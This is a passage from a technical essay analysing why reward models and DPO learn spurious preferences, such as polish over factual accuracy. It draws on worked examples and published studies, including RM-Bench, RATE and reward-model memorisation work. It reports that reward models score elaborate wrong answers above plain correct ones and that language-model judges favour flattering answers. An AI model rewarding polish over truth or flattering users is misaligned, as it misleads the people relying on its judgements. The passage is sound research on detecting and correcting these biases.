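No scale produces the correct gap of 1.5, because that would require a negative weight on polish. The more polished response usually won in training, so gradient descent starting from zero never makes that weight negative. Even a model that represents accuracy far more strongly than polish can only approach a gap of 1.

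Repeating a quality across several features has the same effect as giving one feature a larger scale. If nine features respond to polish and one to accuracy, each by one unit, all ten weights end at 0.1, and polish again contributes 0.9 to the score. This may be closer to what happens in a language model, where good style shows up in many features.

The choice of optimiser can also change how the model scores an untested trade-off, even when the comparisons are the same and the fit is just as good. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In the example, this cancels the threefold difference between the steps, so both weights rise together and stop at 0.25. The rewards are then 0.25 and 0.75, and the trade-off gap is −0.5.

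If annotators always chose the more accurate response, the steps would never stop, because a larger reward gap would always fit the labels slightly better. With plain gradient descent, the rewards would keep their ratio of one to nine as they grew, so the model would assign an increasingly high probability to people preferring the polished false answer.

### Networks that change their own features

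A linear model only reweights existing features, whereas a neural network also changes its features as it learns. These changes can strengthen the network's early reliance on one feature over another.

Suppose each weight is the product of two equal parameters, as in a very simple two-layer network. The gradient of each parameter then contains the other as a factor, so a weight grows at a rate proportional to its current size. If both weights start at 0.01 and polish again has three times the scale of accuracy, the polish weight grows by a factor of $k^3$ while the accuracy weight grows by a factor of $k$. Training stops when $k$ is about 3.2, with rewards of 0.03 per unit of accuracy and 0.97 per unit of polish, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 in the single-layer model. Smaller starting weights make the outcome more lopsided, and when they start at 0.001, the reward per unit of accuracy ends below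 0.01.

Accuracy predicts the labels in these data exactly as well as polish does, but its weight stays smaller because each training step is proportional to the remaining prediction error. Once the model has removed that error by relying on polish, the accuracy weight stops growing. Researchers call this gradient starvation. A related term, simplicity bias, describes networks' tendency to rely on the simplest pattern that predicts the labels.

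Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) review both ideas in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* and argue that the existing theories cover losses on single examples and don't extend to comparisons. This seems too strong for linear models, because the paper reduces DPO to logistic regression on difference vectors, and gradient descent treats a difference vector like any other input. But the theory is missing for deep networks trained on comparisons.

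It is also unclear which attribute is simpler to learn. A network trained from scratch would surely learn to recognise fluent prose before it learned to check facts, but a reward model starts from a language model that has already learned many facts.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model gets its features from its base model, the language model it is built from. If the developer trains only the final layer, pretraining has already fixed the features' scales, and the calculation above applies directly. If two developers used identical comparisons but different base models, one with three times the scale on polish and the other with three times the scale on accuracy, their reward models would make the same predictions on every training pair. But the first would put the polished false answer ahead by 0.8, and the second would put it behind by 0.8. Training the whole network lets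 the scales change, but they still start from the base model's values.

The way a model computes its reward also affects how it generalises. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces, using the same language model, comparisons and loss for both. The implicit ones rely more on superficial cues in the wording and often generalise worse when the wording changes.

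DPO also inherits behaviour from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes the polished false answer three times as often as the plain true one. If polish and truth have the same scale, training produces an implicit reward gap of zero for this pair, so the odds stay at three to one. If polish has three times the scale of truth, the gap is −0.8, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of the true answer fall by a further factor of about 3,000.

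A base model's earlier training may also protect it against spurious correlations. Moya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on invented hotel comparisons. It still chose correctly 64% of the time after they reversed the spurious correlations, while a small network they trained from scratch on a different task was correct only about 25% of the time. Llama had presumably already learned that price and star rating matter more to guests than street numbers. However, the two experiments differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

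### Seeds that agree on held-out data

Training runs also differ in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. In the running example, gradient descent adds only multiples of (1, 3) to the weights, so it never changes the part of the starting weights at right angles to that direction. That part has no effect on any training pair, or on any held-out pair from the same source, but it shifts the trade-off gap.

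Suppose each starting weight is random with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, and polish has three times the scale of truth. Across seeds, the trade-off gap then averages −0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.95. Roughly one seed in five ranks the plain true answer first and the rest rank the polished false one first, although all of them have exactly the same held-out accuracy.

In practice, runs with different seeds usually differ less than this, because they all share a base model and often start the new parts of the network close to zero. In the hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues trained with five seeds. Accuracy under reversed correlations averaged 64.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. Some of the training pairs contained trade-offs, which also limited the spread.

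Disagreement between seeds is a useful warning that the comparisons leave something open, and some ensemble methods rely on it. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the comparisons leave nothing open. If every seed in the running example starts very near zero, they all reach the same wrong gap of about −0.8.

### Spurious weight with unlimited data

The problem described so far arises from a direction in which the comparisons never vary. Moya and colleagues make the stronger claim that DPO gives weight to spurious attributes even when $\Sigma$ is invertible, so that no direction is undetermined, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. A spurious attribute predicts preference in the training data but does not itself make a response better. Attributes that do make a response better are called causal.

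In the running example, people mildly dislike polish, so polish isn't strictly spurious. For the rest of this section, suppose instead that people are indifferent to polish, that the true reward is 1 per unit of accuracy, and that accuracy and polish now correlate strongly but imperfectly.

Moya and colleagues analyse a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its attributes plus a constant that depends on the prompt. DPO's implicit reward is then linear, with some weights $w$. Let $d$ be the difference vector of a comparison, always taken as the chosen response minus the rejected one, and let $\mu$ be its average. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to $w$ is

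$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d))\, d\,\big]$$

For small gaps, $1 - \sigma(t)$ is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{t}{4}$. The error is below 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps up to 2. With this approximation the gradient becomes $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma w$, and setting it to zero gives

$$w = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

With one causal attribute $c$ and one spurious attribute $s$, the spurious weight is

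$$w_s = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from the mean difference $\mu_s$, which is positive if chosen responses are more polished on average. The second comes from $\Sigma_{cs}$, which measures how far accuracy and polish vary together. Moya and colleagues call the first channel mean spurious bias and the second correlation leakage. Their theorem states that if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is nonzero, then $w_s$ is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only when the two terms cancel exactly. Such cases have measure zero, so a randomly chosen $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would almost never produce one.

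The formula does not include the number of comparisons, so more data of the same kind cannot change the result. A second theorem splits the harm after deployment into an estimation error and a shift term, and only the estimation error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The lay summary of the ICML paper *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* concludes that more training data will not fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes.

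### When the two terms cancel

The algebra is correct, but it treats $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as if they could vary independently. In a real dataset the labels connect them. Suppose that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula with true weights $w^*$. If the first response of a pair minus the second is $d$, people choose the first with probability $\sigma(w^* \cdot d)$, which contributes $d$ to the average, and otherwise they choose the second, which contributes $-d$. The expected contribution is

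$$\big(2\sigma(w^* \cdot d) - 1\big)\, d \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w^* \cdot d)\, d$$

Averaging over all pairs gives $\mu \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma w^*$. Substituting this into the solution above gives $w = 2\,\Sigma^{-1} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma w^* = w^*$. Training therefore recovers the true weights, including a weight of zero on any spurious attribute.

A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose the differences in accuracy and in polish each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Chosen responses then lead by about 0.5 on accuracy and 0.45 on polish. Both channels are active, since $\mu_s = 0.45$ and $\Sigma_{cs} = 0.9$, but the numerator of $w_s$ is $2\,(1 \times 0.45 - 0.9 \times 0.5) = 0$.

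This does not depend on the approximation. With unlimited data, the true weights make the gradient of the full logistic loss exactly zero, and an invertible $\Sigma$ ensures that no other weights do. The shift term in the second theorem is then also zero, because the same weights minimize the loss before and after the correlation changes. The exceptions may have measure zero among all combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but they include every dataset in which people judge by the causal attributes according to Bradley-Terry. The results of Zhu and colleagues and of Pukdee and colleagues lead to the same conclusion, since both guarantee recovery of the true preferences wherever the comparisons provide coverage.

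A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), repeats the claim about unlimited data while assuming that preferences depend only on causal attributes, which it calls core features. That assumption alone does not produce spurious weight, which also depends on how choice rates vary with those attributes, what the model can observe and how training ends.

### What has to go wrong instead

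When correlation is high, a small change can upset the cancellation. In the numerical case, if chosen responses led by 0.50 on polish instead of 0.45, the learned weights would be 0.53 on both accuracy and polish, instead of 1 on accuracy and 0 on polish. Several ordinary departures from the ideal case can upset the cancellation in this way.

The simplest explanation is that annotators reward polish, perhaps because they take it as a sign of accuracy, which is again a problem of wrong labels.

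In a second departure, people care only about accuracy, but their choices do not follow the formula. Suppose that they choose the more accurate response 73% of the time, whether it leads by one unit or by three, and that this response is always one unit more polished. The difference vectors are (1, 1) and (3, 1), so $\Sigma$ is invertible. A 73% rate corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so the weights must satisfy $w_a + w_p = 1$ and $3w_a + w_p = 1$. The only solution gives accuracy a weight of 0 and polish a weight of 1. Training on unlimited data would still produce these weights, although people are indifferent to polish. The conclusion of Moya and colleagues holds in full here.

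Some violations of Bradley-Terry don't have this effect. If the attribute differences follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and choices depend only on $w^* \cdot d$, then $\mu$ still points along $\Sigma w^*$ whatever the shape of the choice curve. The learned weights may be too large or too small overall, but the weight on the spurious attribute stays at zero.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can also shift weight from accuracy to polish. With the correlation at 0.9, adding 0.0125 times the sum of squared weights to the loss gives weights of about 0.73 for accuracy and 0.23 for polish. Splitting the weight between them reduces the sum of squares and only slightly worsens the fit. This is a milder form of the minimum-norm effect, and it fades as the penalty shrinks.

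Stopping training early has a similar effect. The first step of gradient descent from zero moves along $\mu$, which is (0.5, 0.45), so polish initially gets nearly as much weight as accuracy. Under the linear approximation, the polish weight climbs to about 0.40 while the accuracy weight reaches 0.55. The polish weight then falls, but it takes about 14 times as long to drop to 0.05 as it took to climb. A developer who stops when held-out accuracy levels off will probably stop too soon, because the difference between the two weights barely affects how the model ranks most held-out pairs.

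The last departure, probably the most important for language models, is that the reward model may not measure accuracy exactly. Suppose its accuracy feature contains random error with half the variance of accuracy itself, while it measures polish perfectly. People still judge by accuracy alone and follow Bradley-Terry. With unlimited data, the best weights are about 0.28 on the accuracy feature and 0.65 on polish. Polish gets weight because it helps predict the part of accuracy that the feature misses. In a trade-off comparison, however, this makes the model score the polished false answer 0.38 higher on average than the plain true one, when the true answer should score 1 higher.

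### The labels in the published experiments

Moya and colleagues support their theorems with several simulations, and describe in appendices how each one generates data. None of the simulations that show a lasting failure appears to use the ideal case, in which Bradley-Terry labels are based on causal attributes that the model reads exactly, $\Sigma$ is invertible, there is no penalty, and training runs to convergence.

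| Experiment | What the simulated labels depend on | Likely source of the spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests on linear models | All attributes, including the spurious ones | The labels reward it |
| Gradient-descent run without a label rule | Nothing, since the researchers draw the winner-minus-loser differences directly | A mean difference unconnected to $\Sigma$ |
| Gradient-descent run with causal labels | Causal attributes only | Incomplete training, at least in part |
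| Linear test with reversed correlations | Causal attributes only | A limit on the weights, and probably something more |
| Reward model for five items | Causal attributes only | $\Sigma$ is not invertible |
| Neural network | A hidden quality score | A shortcut that measures quality better than the causal features do |

The gradient-descent run with causal labels comes closest to the ideal case. Moya and colleagues trained on 10,000 comparisons for 15,000 steps and repeated the run with 30 seeds. The spurious weights rose past the predicted value, then drifted down but ended above it. The researchers attribute the excess to gaps that grew too large for the linear approximation. But the cancellation would also make the weights rise and then fall, and the run may have been too short. By a rough calculation from the step size, a spurious attribute would still have about 5% of the true causal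 weight at the end if the correlation was 0.5, and about 15% if it was 0.75.

The linear test with reversed correlations is harder to explain. It uses five causal and five spurious features with a correlation of 0.75, and its labels follow Bradley-Terry on the causal features. As the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 comparisons, accuracy on data with the correlation reversed levelled off just below 50%. The model had a very small penalty, and the length of its weight vector was limited to 1. If the true weight vector is longer than that, the limit will shift some weight to the spurious features. But with Gaussian features of equal scale, the limit can raise a spurious weight to at most 0.75 of its causal counterpart, and such a model would still choose correctly more than half the time after the reversal. Something else must have contributed, such as a larger scale for the spurious features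 or a direct link between them and the labels.

In the five-item experiment, one causal attribute with a true weight of 0.1 always changes together with the spurious attribute, so the comparisons fix only the sum of their weights, as with accuracy and polish in the running example. Gradient descent from zero would give each a weight of 0.05. More data cannot help here because the comparisons leave a direction undetermined. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that $\Sigma$ is invertible.

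The neural-network experiment gives the most striking result. Moya and colleagues draw a hidden quality score for each response, and simulated annotators choose between two responses by applying Bradley-Terry to their scores. The network never receives the score itself. Its inputs are a scrambled mixture of three ingredients:

- ten causal features, each equal to the quality score plus noise as large as the score's own variation
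- ten spurious features with a correlation of 0.9 with quality
- one shortcut feature, which is six times the quality score plus a little noise

The researchers trained a three-layer network on between 2,000 and 128,000 comparisons, using five seeds, then tested it on pairs in which the spurious features and the shortcut pointed to the worse response. Accuracy stayed near 25% regardless of the amount of data, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding ties between equally good responses to the training data did help.

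This is probably because the shortcut is much less noisy than the causal features. Using the numbers in the appendix, the noise in the shortcut is 0.15 divided by 6, or 0.025, in units of quality. Averaging all ten causal features would still leave noise of about 0.32, more than twelve times as much. A network trained to predict the labels as well as possible should therefore rely almost entirely on the shortcut, and more comparisons only make the shortcut's advantage clearer. The shortcut also has the largest scale, so gradient descent would favour it anyway.

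More data of the same kind would not fix this failure. But the experiment does not show that preference training favours spurious attributes over causal ones that the model can detect equally well, because the causal features here are noisy measurements of what annotators care about, while the shortcut is a precise one.

Reward models for text are probably in a similar position, because they can detect polish from the text alone but can check only some of the facts. If so, adding comparisons in which the polished answer is also the accurate one will do little to help them rank a plain, true answer above a polished, false one. With the same labels, a reward model may rank the two correctly if it is trained from a base model that has learned more facts, or if it can look facts up.

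## Factual accuracy and style when they come apart

The running example assumes that accuracy and polish rise and fall together, and real comparisons come close to this pattern. Researchers have tested what reward models do when one is high and the other is low by computing labels from known grades, retraining models many times and editing responses one attribute at a time.

### Why good attributes arrive together

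Developers often take the two responses in a comparison from different language models, and a more capable model tends to be better at everything. It gets more facts right, follows instructions more closely and writes smoother prose. Suppose that a response's accuracy and its polish each equal the ability of the model that wrote it plus an independent random part. Let $V$ be the average squared difference in ability between the two writers, and $N$ the variance that the random parts add to the difference on each attribute. The correlation between the two differences, measured around zero, is then

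$$\rho = \frac{V}{V+N}$$

Two responses from the same model give a correlation of zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback, which corresponds to a $V$ about 1.7 times as large as $N$. If $V$ is 19 times as large as $N$, the correlation is 0.95. The Olmo 3 pairs are probably closer to 0.95, because their responses come from deliberately unequal models.

Language models have recognisable habits of phrasing and layout. A reward model can therefore learn to identify which model wrote a response and use that to predict the winner of a comparison, without evaluating the response itself.

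Some attributes are correlated even when one model writes both responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and brevity. A complete answer usually needs some elaboration, so few answers are both complete and succinct. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that length is similarly a proxy for thoroughness, and jargon for expertise.

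The labels can be correct in all these cases, but labelling errors are another source of correlation. Raters who cannot check a claim may judge it by how confident it sounds, so polished responses win comparisons they should lose. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that raters also favour vague statements, because these are harder to prove wrong.

Trade-off comparisons do not fix this fault. In the running example, 82% of people choose the plain true answer over the polished false one. Suppose that half of the raters cannot check the facts and 70% of that half choose the polished answer, while 82% of the other half still choose the true one. The overall share who choose the true answer then falls to 56%, and the apparent reward gap drops from 1.5 to 0.24.

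### A closer look at the UltraFeedback models

In the UltraFeedback results, a higher training correlation lowered accuracy by almost seven points on opposed pairs and by less than two on same-source pairs. Labelling faults cannot explain these results, but the details of the set-up suggest an explanation.

Each training set held 15,000 comparisons, and the correlation was between the differences in the two grades. If those differences follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the share of comparisons that pose a trade-off is

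$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This gives 50% at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. So even the training set with the highest correlation should have had around 2,000 trade-off comparisons. A model given the two grades as inputs could easily have learned the weights from that many.

The reward models received only text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar passed each response through the language model Llama-3-8B and trained a small network on the resulting embeddings, leaving Llama unchanged. The true reward gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness. If the grades are whole numbers, the more truthful response in an opposed pair has the higher reward only when it leads by at least four grades on truthfulness and trails by just one on instruction-following. A model that used instruction-following alone would therefore rank almost every opposed pair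 correctly, apart from exact ties, but the trained models ranked at most 64.5% correctly.

So the main obstacle was probably reading the grades from the text, rather than weighing them. The modest 69.3% on same-source pairs also suggests this, because the labels contained no noise except in ties. This is the same problem as the imperfect accuracy feature, except that here instruction-following is the poorly measured attribute and truthfulness takes the place of polish.

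Poor reading would also explain the 4.8-point gap between the two tests at zero correlation, because a noisy scorer more often misorders pairs whose opposed grades partly cancel. The drop on opposed pairs is therefore a better measure of the harm from correlation than the ten-point gap between the tests at a correlation of 0.9.

The choice of stopping point may have added to the harm. For each reward model, the researchers kept the version with the highest accuracy on validation pairs that had the same correlation as the training set. Misjudging the trade-off barely lowers a model's accuracy on those pairs.

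### Exceptions that a reward model memorises

Training on a small number of trade-off comparisons helps only if the reward model generalizes from them. A linear model with two weights must generalize, but a large network can instead memorize each comparison as an exception.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this in two datasets labelled by people. PRISM has about 58,000 comparisons, and the responses in the first turn of each conversation come from a pool of 21 language models. The English part of Community, which they used, has about 137,000 comparisons, and a single model wrote every response. For each dataset, they trained the same reward model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, 25 separate times, each on a different subset. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five.

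Counterfactual memorisation is the average probability that the reward model gives to the person's actual choice over training runs that include the comparison, minus the average over runs that leave it out. If the average is 0.9 with the comparison and 0.3 without it, the model has memorised the answer instead of working it out from other comparisons.

In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as users did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 to 0.85. When a response from a highly ranked language model lost, the reward models did much worse if they had not trained on that comparison. These are trade-off comparisons because the language model's overall rank conflicts with the quality of one response, and the reward models seem to have learned many of them individually.

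Community has no such clue, since the same writer wrote all its responses, but the reward models learned another. They did much worse on unseen comparisons from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics that would explain the worse performance.

In both datasets, the reward models predicted choices on unseen pairs better when the chosen response was longer or more complex than the alternative, and when it complied with the request. They tended to predict choices of shorter responses and refusals correctly only after training on those pairs. The most heavily memorised comparisons in PRISM included some where the user preferred a one-word answer.

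To find these patterns, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated each response for 84 attributes, such as length, emotion and compliance. They added the datasets' information about users and writers, then trained a small network to predict three quantities for each comparison: the average with it in training, the average without it, and the difference. The network explained 52% of the variation on unseen comparisons in PRISM and 38% in Community. For memorisation, it explained 39% and 33%. A standard method based on Shapley values then divided each prediction among the attributes.

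A regression like this can locate a reward model's errors, which helps a developer decide which comparisons to collect next, but it cannot identify which attribute causes them. If accuracy and polish always rise and fall together in the data, the regression has no more evidence for dividing the credit between them than the reward model had, and the Shapley method divides it by convention. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations.

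The reliance on length is also hard to call excessive because even a perfect reward model does better on typical outcomes than on upsets. In the running example, people choose the more accurate response in a small-contrast pair 73% of the time. A perfect model gives the observed choice a probability of 0.73 when that response wins and 0.27 when it loses. A regression on unseen pairs would therefore find that the model does better when the more accurate response won, even though it gives accuracy the right weight. Similarly, success on pairs where the longer response won shows that the reward models predict longer responses will win, but showing that they predict this too strongly requires evidence about when people want a short answer.

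Training for three passes through the data probably exaggerated the amount of memorisation. Accuracy on validation comparisons peaked after one pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community, and fell to 63% and 69% by the end. The researchers chose the longer schedule partly to study memorisation. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar patterns.

If the result holds for ordinary training, it makes the calculation for simple models less reassuring. In that calculation, 50 trade-off pairs among 10,000 were enough to make the model favour the accurate answer, but a network that memorises those 50 pairs as exceptions will still favour the polished false answer in a new pair.

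### Changing one attribute at a time

A more direct way to find out what a reward model rewards is to change one attribute of a response, keep the rest fixed and compare the scores. Such audits need no human labels, and they work even when the training comparisons don't determine how the change should affect the score.

The reward model in the running example learned 0.1 per unit of accuracy and 0.9 per unit of polish. Adding a unit of polish to a response without changing its facts therefore raises its score by 0.9, while correcting the facts by one unit without changing the prose raises it by 0.1. Average scores in the collected data don't show this difference, because responses that are one unit more polished are also one unit more accurate. They score 1.0 higher on average whichever attribute is compared, which would suggest that the model weights both equally.

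Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define an attribute's effect on a reward model's score as an average treatment effect, the average change in score when only that attribute changes. They instruct a language model to rewrite each text, altering that attribute and nothing else. This costs only about $60 for 25,000 film reviews, but the language model also makes changes outside its instructions, such as correcting spelling or adjusting the tone or length.

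Small side effects of an edit can badly distort an audit's result. Suppose an editor who corrects the facts also tidies the prose by a third of a unit. The score then rises by 0.1 for the accuracy and 0.3 for the polish, so the measured effect of accuracy is four times the true one. An audit ought to catch models that give little weight to the attribute under study and a lot to the one that changes by accident, but the distortion is greatest for those models.

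Reber and colleagues control for an editor's unintended changes by rewriting the text twice. They ask the editor to change the attribute, then change it back, and they compare the two rewrites, ignoring the original. If the editor tidies the prose on every pass, both rewrites are equally tidy, so the tidying doesn't affect the comparison.

In one example of the correction, the researchers added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured how much the first letter affected a reward model's scores. It should have no effect. One review with typing errors scored −7.6. The editor rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again, still without errors, and the score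 stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As the researchers added more typing errors, the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The proof that the method works assumes that the editor's side effects do not depend on the direction of the change, and that they add to the reward without interacting with the other attributes. Both assumptions are doubtful for factual accuracy. A language model may alter the text differently when it adds an error than when it removes one. And if polish raises the reward more in a true answer than in a false one, side effects on polish will not cancel.

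An average effect can also hide differences between types of responses. Reber and colleagues distinguished an attribute's effect on responses that already have it from its effect on responses that lack it, and found that the two can differ substantially. Similarly, an audit that tests polish on mostly true answers mainly measures how much polish changes the score of a true answer. To learn how a reward model scores polished false answers, the auditor has to start with false answers.

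Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found that length, complexity and helpfulness affected scores much less than simple averages suggested. Some reports of "length bias" may therefore reflect test data in which longer answers were also better in other ways. The developers of one reward model had tried to remove the length bias of an earlier one. The new model had improved less than simple averages suggested, and may have started to penalise complexity.

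### Asking people about the same edited pairs

An audit measures how much weight a reward model gives an attribute, but someone still has to decide how much it should give. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also showed the edited pairs to people. They chose five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each, they took 100 questions, used the double-rewrite method to produce pairs that differed mainly in that attribute, and collected three human judgements per pair. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons.

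On average across the attributes, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The attributes correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. Similarly, people in the running example mildly dislike polish, but gradient descent gives it a positive weight.

These averages cover very different cases. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too, and the scores conflicted with people's preferences on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted on more than half.

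Part of the disagreement between reward models and people comes from how the researchers measured it. A reward model gives the same answer every time, so if it scores lists even slightly higher, it will choose the list in every pair that is otherwise identical. But if each person has a 60% chance of preferring the list, a majority of three will prefer it in about 65% of pairs. A reward model that correctly learned this mild preference would therefore disagree with the majority in about 35% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a good model should favour the altered version about as often as people do, but this is right only if people's preferences differ by question rather than by person.

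This kind of noise cannot account for the results on jargon and vagueness, because a model that always took the more popular side would agree with most majorities. The way the measure treats ties might explain some of the results, though. People could declare a tie, and the published formula counts every pair without a majority for the altered version as a vote against it, so the figures may include pairs in which people saw no difference.

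Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges, including GPT-4o. These chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The reward models were much closer to people. Developers who use such judges to label comparisons may therefore introduce a bias toward flattery into the labels that human raters did not have.

### Plain correct answers against elaborate wrong ones

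That study did not include factual accuracy among its five attributes, so it does not show how much correctness a reward model would give up for style. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests this directly. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, the benchmark has about 1,330 prompts, each with a good answer and a bad one that differ subtly in content. Both answers come in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and other formatting. Comparing each good version with each bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "Easy" comparisons, the good answer has the more elaborate style. In the three "Normal" ones, the styles match. In the three "Hard" ones, the bad answer has the more elaborate style, so the true answer is the plainer one.

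*RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models and concluded that even the best struggled to beat random guessing when style favored the wrong answer. More recently, in *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models in the standard way from Qwen3 language models and compared them with existing reward models. The last two columns below are rough estimates calculated from their figures, assuming that score gaps follow a normal distribution. They show how much a correct answer and a more elaborate style each shift the score gap on average, in standard deviations.

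| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Effect of correctness | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 78.0% | 69.2% | 54.9% | 0.45 | 0.32 |

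The smaller Qwen3 model weighs style more heavily than correctness, and picks the elaborate wrong answer more often than the plain correct one. The model with the best Hard score has the worst Easy and Normal scores. It is less influenced by style than the others, but also worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

Scores by subject suggest that reward models struggle partly because they fail to detect mistakes. Across the nine comparisons, style favours the correct and incorrect answers equally often, so a model that ignored content would average 50%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B averages 91.9% on safety questions, 54.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. It can recognise an unsafe answer but can barely tell a correct proof or program from a subtly wrong one, so style decides many of the comparisons.

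How much weight a reward model gives to style also depends on the training method, not only on the comparisons. Liu and colleagues retrained the Qwen3-4B model on the same comparisons, but gave less weight to those where a superficial change to the chosen response sharply changed the model's score gap. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, and accuracy on Easy pairs barely changed.

*RM-Bench* also found that models trained with DPO did better than ordinary reward models. This conflicts with the controlled comparison, in which DPO's implicit rewards relied more on superficial cues. Benchmarks usually compare finished models that differ in many ways, so the controlled comparison is probably better evidence of DPO's effect.

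### Missing combinations or biased labels

A reward model could score certain styles highly because raters prefer them or because style and substance always vary together in its training data. One way to tell is to check whether raters still prefer an attribute when nothing else changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues made this comparison with 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data.

When only one of the two responses in a training pair used jargon, raters chose that response 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, where the jargon added no substance, people chose the version with jargon less often than that, while the reward models gave it the higher score far more often. Jargon probably won in training because it came with expert content, but the reward models credited the jargon itself. They failed on jargon without expert content, a combination that was rare in training.

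Raters chose the response with a list in 65.5% of the training pairs, and did so even more often in pairs that differed only in the list. A reward model that scores lists higher has therefore learned a preference that raters hold. But people who prefer a list when the content is equal might still reject one with a false entry, and neither set of pairs measures how much accuracy they would give up for a list.

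People's choices correlated with vagueness about equally in the training data and the edited pairs, so the reward models' preference for vague answers probably doesn't come from raters who especially liked them. Vague answers often touch on many points, and the reward models may have scored this as thoroughness. The evidence is weak, however, because most of the edited pairs were answers to specialist questions about language technology, while the training data were much broader.

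Experiments with planted attributes avoid rater bias because the researchers decide what makes a response correct. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant patterns in 10% or 90% of the training examples and fine-tuned language models with three methods, including DPO. They measured the models' own answers rather than reward scores. When the pattern was a particular word in correct solutions to arithmetic problems, models trained with DPO did about as well at 90% as at 10%, or slightly better. When the pattern was "no answer" as the chosen response to questions about a document, accuracy dropped sharply at 90%. A likely reason is that the second pattern competes with correctness, since a model can add a word and still get the sum right but cannot both refuse to answer and answer correctly.

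The main findings sort as follows:

| Finding | Biased labels as a cause | Missing or rare combinations as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on opposed UltraFeedback pairs | Ruled out, since a rule computed the labels | Yes, made worse by poor reading of the grades |
| Reliance on the writer's identity in PRISM | Unlikely, since the ranking of writers matches users' own | Yes, because weaker writers seldom win |
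| Reliance on length and compliance | Possible | Possible |
| Taste for jargon | Minor at most | Likely |
| Taste for vagueness | Unlikely | Likely, but on thin evidence |
| Language-model judges' taste for flattery | Yes, wherever these judges supply the labels | Not tested |
| Elaborate wrong answers beating plain right ones in *RM-Bench* | Possible | Possible |

The last row is the closest to the running example. It remains open because the benchmark evaluates finished reward models without examining their training data. Settling it would require counting how often the training comparisons paired a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one, and checking which one the raters chose.

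## Helpfulness and harmlessness judged on separate prompts

To work out which comparisons a dataset lacks, one has to know how it was collected. The collection of HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic gathered for an early chat assistant, is well documented. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate jobs for crowdworkers hired online.

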